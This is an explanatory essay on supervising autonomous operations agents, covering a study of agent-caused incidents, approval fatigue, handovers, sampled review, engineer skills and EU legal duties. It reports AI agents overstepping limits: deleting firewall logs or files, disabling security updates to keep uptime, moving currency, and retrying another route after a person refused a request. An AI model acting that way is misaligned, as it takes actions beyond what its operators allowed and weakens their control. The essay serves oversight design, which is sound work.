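*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera, is the largest attempt to count such failures. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, research, news and developers' discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they describe as verified and relevant to businesses, and 188 of these make up the headline figure.

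Halamish and Tokarev first define the 188 cases as ones in which AI systems harmed an organisation without an outside attacker, and later as ones that directly involved production environments. A case can meet one definition and not the other, so it is unclear what the 188 have in common. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, or 218 in all, which matches neither 188 nor 344.

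Several of the reported incidents fit the subject poorly. One user lost most of the contents of a Windows computer, and another found that an agent had moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two trading wallets. Both failures may be real, but neither clearly involved an organisation's production system. A leak of customer records from a company's chatbot seems to have come from badly configured storage rather than anything an agent did. Three supposedly separate incidents each produced a $47,000 bill, so some may be retellings of the same story.

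Halamish and Tokarev's entry on PocketOS is at least partly wrong. They write that some recent data was permanently lost, but Railway had announced a full recovery a month before they wrote this. They don't report how often their manual review overruled the model, so it is hard to estimate how many similar errors remain.

Cyera sells software for controlling AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion that organisations "significantly" underestimate the risk of autonomous AI. Two months after the study, it published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) in a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. This commercial interest doesn't make the study's cases false, but it is a reason to want a full list of them, with sources, before relying on the total.

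Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December. They connect the rise with the spread of coding agents, which is plausible because more use would produce more failures even if agents were becoming safer. If cases rose fivefold while use rose tenfold, the risk per action would have halved. Press interest probably also grew over those months.

They also argue that many failures never become public, and they are probably right, since a company that quietly restores a deleted table has little reason to announce it. So the collection could include irrelevant cases and also miss most of the relevant ones. An operator can learn more from the individual cases than from the total. The 65 cases that Halamish and Tokarev classify as deletions would be good faults to rehearse on a copy of the system, once someone has checked each against its original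 report.

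## What people remain responsible for

When agents act without waiting for approval, people do their work before and after each action. People at the payment company would still set the agents' objectives and limits, take over problems the agents escalate, review a sample of completed actions, change permissions, and answer for any harm.

People need to set objectives carefully because an agent can meet one in a way nobody wanted. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries warn that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In another example, an insider asks an agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An agent's limits therefore have to depend on its task as well as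 its login's permissions. An agent working on a memory alert shouldn't have access to firewall logs, even if it needs them for other incidents.

The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own permissions, so a person would have to approve any increase. Someone should check every few months for permissions an agent no longer uses and remove them.

### Why approving everything fails

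A company that is nervous about its agents might have an engineer approve every action. If the agents make 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check properly, the checking takes ten hours. An engineer who can spare only one hour has 18 seconds for each request and will end up approving requests without checking them properly.

Suppose 10 of the 200 requests are harmful. An engineer who rushes through all of them in an hour might catch 30% of the harmful ones and let seven through. If software picks out the 20 riskiest requests, and these include eight of the harmful ones, the engineer can spend three minutes on each in the same hour. An engineer who catches 80% of those eight stops six or seven, so only three or four harmful actions run, including the two that nobody checked. The catch rates are guesses, but checking everything is better only if the hurried engineer catches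 more than 64% of the harmful requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and concludes that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe.

Sending fewer requests doesn't guarantee careful review, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Fatigue probably doesn't explain much of that, since there were only 18 requests.

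A second group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as deleting something. They received only about 11 requests each, yet about 60% of the overreaching actions ran. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. In the third group, a model reviewed each action and blocked 14.5 percentage points more overreach than the standing rules did.

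On-call engineers know their systems far better than Yan's participants knew the simulated tools, and the groups differed in more than the number of requests. Still, an operator should settle as many cases as possible in advance with "allow" or "never", because an "ask" rule leaves the decision to someone who may be half asleep.

Approvers also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the request was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A request to drain a site should therefore show the dry run's results as well as the command.

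A high approval rate is weak evidence that an agent deserves more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One interviewee had refused several requests, and the agent tried another approach. A refusal should pause the whole task until the engineer has explained why they refused.

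Fatigue grows with the number of requests, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, can affect even the first one. An engineer who reads the agent's explanation first may notice only the evidence that fits it, so for important decisions it would help to show the graphs before the agent's conclusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to oversee an agent while trying to get their own work done with it. A company can avoid this conflict by giving high-risk approvals to someone who isn't responsible for ending the incident quickly.

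### A handover that an engineer can use

The cyber agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain. An engineer then has a minute or two to understand what the agent may have spent ten minutes finding out.

Zhao and colleagues want the record of an investigation to separate observed facts, each with its source and time, from inferences, each with a stated uncertainty. That record is too long to read at three in the morning, so the handover should fit on one screen and link to the full record. Suppose the payment agent proposes rolling back the evening's release, but the rollback would also remove a security patch. The agent may not remove the patch on its own.

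| Part of the handover | Payment incident at 3:14 |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to roll back the release and lose a security patch. Memory will fill again at about 3:50 |
| Effect on customers | 8% of payments failed from 2:40 to 3:02; payments are succeeding now |
| What is known | Memory is rising by two points a minute at sites A and B, which run the new release, and is level at site C, which runs the old one |
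| What is suspected | The new release probably has a memory leak; the agent hasn't found the faulty code |
| What the agent tried | It restarted the payment programs at A and B at 3:02 |
| What is still in place | Four extra servers at A, and a paused rollout to C |
| Who is in control | The agent, until the engineer accepts |

The decision and its deadline come first because the engineer may not have time to read the rest. The last row matters because an engineer and an agent can undo each other's changes. The agent can keep trying permitted fixes until the engineer accepts. After that, it should only read data unless the engineer asks it to do more. If nobody accepts within five minutes, the software should page the next person.

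A company can test its handovers by showing old ones to an engineer who wasn't on call and asking what to do next. If the engineer has to search the logs before answering, the handover was incomplete.

### Reviewing a sample of completed actions

Most actions run before anyone sees them, so someone has to check some of them afterwards. The table shows a possible starting point for these checks at the payment company, whose agents make 6,000 requests in a 30-day month.

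| What to review | Number a month | Number reviewed | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts of one program | 3,500 | 60 at random | About 2% |
| Added capacity | 2,300 | 30 at random | About 1% |
| Canary rollbacks | 150 | 30 at random | 20% |
| Site drains | 10 | All | 100% |
| Requests that the gateway or a person refused | 40 | All | 100% |
| Alerts the agent closed without acting | 900 | 60 at random | About 7% |

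At ten minutes each, these 230 reviews take about 38 hours a month, compared with 300 hours to approve every request. The last row belongs in the routine even though it isn't part of the 6,000 requests, because when an agent wrongly ignores a fault, there is no bad action for a reviewer to find.

The number of actions reviewed matters more than the percentage. If 5% of restarts are wrong, a random sample of 60 will very probably include a mistake, whether there were 600 restarts or 3,500 (by the earlier rule of 3 ÷ *p*). For added capacity, where mistakes do little harm, it is enough to detect an error rate of 10%, which takes 30 reviews. People can review every drain because drains are rare. They also review every refused request, because the cyber agencies advise operators to prioritize cases in which a safeguard was triggered or a reviewer denied an action.

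Random samples can miss unusual incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google chooses a varied set of incidents for manual review using stratified sampling, which divides incidents into groups and takes some from each. The payment company could group its restarts by service and time of day, so the sample always includes some from the busiest hour.

Reviewers should look at the evidence the agent had at the time, decide what they would have done, and then compare that with the agent's choice. They should also check whether customers recovered. Any mistakes they find count under the rules for demoting the agent. Like tests, reviews are very unlikely to reveal a rare disaster, such as the one restart in 20,000 that corrupts stored payments.

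### Whether engineers should keep practising

Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The main danger is that people then get the hardest cases but lose the practice they need to handle them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so the loss of skill may not show until the next generation.

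Suppose the payment company has eight on-call engineers and 40 incidents a month, or five each. If agents resolve 36 of them, each engineer handles one incident every two months, and it is always one the agents couldn't resolve.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it counterproductive to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills". They want engineers to become architects who define the agents' limits, curate the reference answers for tests and govern what the agents do. Palcuie is more cautious. The description of his talk on using Claude for incidents says the aim is to bring AI into on-call work "without eroding human expertise", and that automated tools still can't replace human judgement.

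An outage that also disables the agents is a good test of these views. Suppose the payment company loses its main cloud region, and with it the agents, their connection to the model and the staff login system. Engineers would then have to solve a hard problem with little recent practice, which is what Bainbridge feared. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to restore the software that manages physical servers without a written procedure for that failure. The problem is especially acute for companies that run AI models. Palcuie's team, for example, can't count on Claude to diagnose its own outage.

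Google is right that some old skills would be of little use, since nobody could restart thousands of machines by hand in time. Well-designed limits would also prevent some outages from spreading, provided the gateway still works when the model doesn't. But limits can't restore a service that has already failed. People also need to know how systems break to design good limits, and most engineers learn this by handling incidents. Google's own tests need on-call engineers to confirm which mitigation worked, so its plan still depends on people with that experience.

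Engineers should therefore keep practising diagnosis and a few emergency actions, and can let their other operational skills lapse. The payment company needs a way to restart, roll back and drain without the agents. Engineers can do this with fixed scripts, run from a computer outside the main region that has offline copies of the runbooks and a login independent of the usual system. The scripts should go through the gateway when it is running and use an emergency route when it isn't. Any use of the emergency route should alert several people.

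Drills show whether engineers can run production without the agents. Once a quarter, the company could switch off the agents, the team chat and the normal login system on a copy of production, then inject a memory leak. It should time how long the engineers take to find the right action and note every expired password and outdated instruction. The cyber agencies also recommend testing how staff would contain and recover from a compromised agent, which means working without it.

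Manual days give engineers practice on real incidents. One weekday a month, outside busy periods, the agents can run in shadow mode while people do the work. At 40 incidents a month, however, a manual day brings only one or two, so each of the eight engineers would handle about two a year and would need drills for the rest of their practice.

### Legal duties in December 2026

An agent can't be fined or sued, so the company that runs it, or sometimes its supplier, has to answer for the harm it does. The cyber agencies recommend that company policies state who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. Inside the company, the accountable person should have the power to change the agent's limits. An engineer who had 18 seconds to approve each of 200 requests couldn't have fixed the system that produced them, even if that engineer is convenient to blame.

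Finding the cause of a mistake can be difficult when several agents contribute to one action. The agencies describe a wrong payment produced by separate planning, retrieval and execution agents, whose logs are too fragmented to show which one made the mistake. Each record should therefore include the model version, the rule that allowed the action and the person who approved the agent's current authority. The agencies also advise running agents where they can't write to the logs.

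The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027. Most operations agents will probably fall outside it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all be met: the system is a safety component, it is used in managing and operating critical infrastructure, and its user is an organisation designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

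The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes a fire alarm controller in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not systems for managing trouble tickets or optimising a network. The 2026 regulation also excludes systems used only for efficiency or automation unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that restarts payment programs is therefore very unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that runs the network for emergency calls might. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's position is that human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, so running an agent in approval mode would not exempt it.

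For systems that do qualify, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". People must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article requires two people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. A company could therefore comply through monitoring, sampled review and a working stop control, without approving each action. If the risk is high enough, though, proportionate oversight may still require approval for some actions.

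Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. The evidence on approvals supports this, since an engineer who knows about automation bias still can't check 200 requests in an hour. Companies also have little official detail to work from. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

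High-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that replaces its agent's model every few months shouldn't rely on this exemption.

For a payment company in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) matters more. It has applied to banks, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025, and makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for its technology risk. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. The detailed rules require the people or functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request it and carry it out. A rollback counts as a change under these rules, though a restart probably doesn't.

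DORA doesn't explicitly require a person to approve every change individually. Management could arguably approve a narrow class of changes in advance, such as canary rollbacks, and have the gateway check that each change belongs to that class. This is an interpretation, so a firm should discuss it with its regulator before relying on it. The rules also allow special procedures for emergency changes, but the firm must assess and approve those changes afterwards.

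Firms must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month. If an agent detects and fixes an outage while the staff are asleep, it is unclear whether the firm is "aware" of it. A cautious firm would count the 24 hours from the agent's first alert and have software notify the staff who classify incidents.

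Auditors also look for separation of duties, meaning that no one person can make a change, approve it and hide the evidence. NIST includes this requirement in its catalogue of security controls, but wrote it with individuals in mind. The cyber agencies adapt it by giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries. Separate roles achieve little if one engineer can edit both the agent's instructions and the gateway's rules, so the company should give those two jobs to different people. An auditor may then accept supervision of the system instead of a second signature on every action.

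The agencies' overall advice is stricter than any of these laws. In the guidance CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well as agreement between several agents. Restarting one of many identical programs could count as low-risk, but draining a payment site at a busy hour could not. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that lets an agent drain sites on its own should record why it departed from the advice and who made that decision before anything goes wrong.
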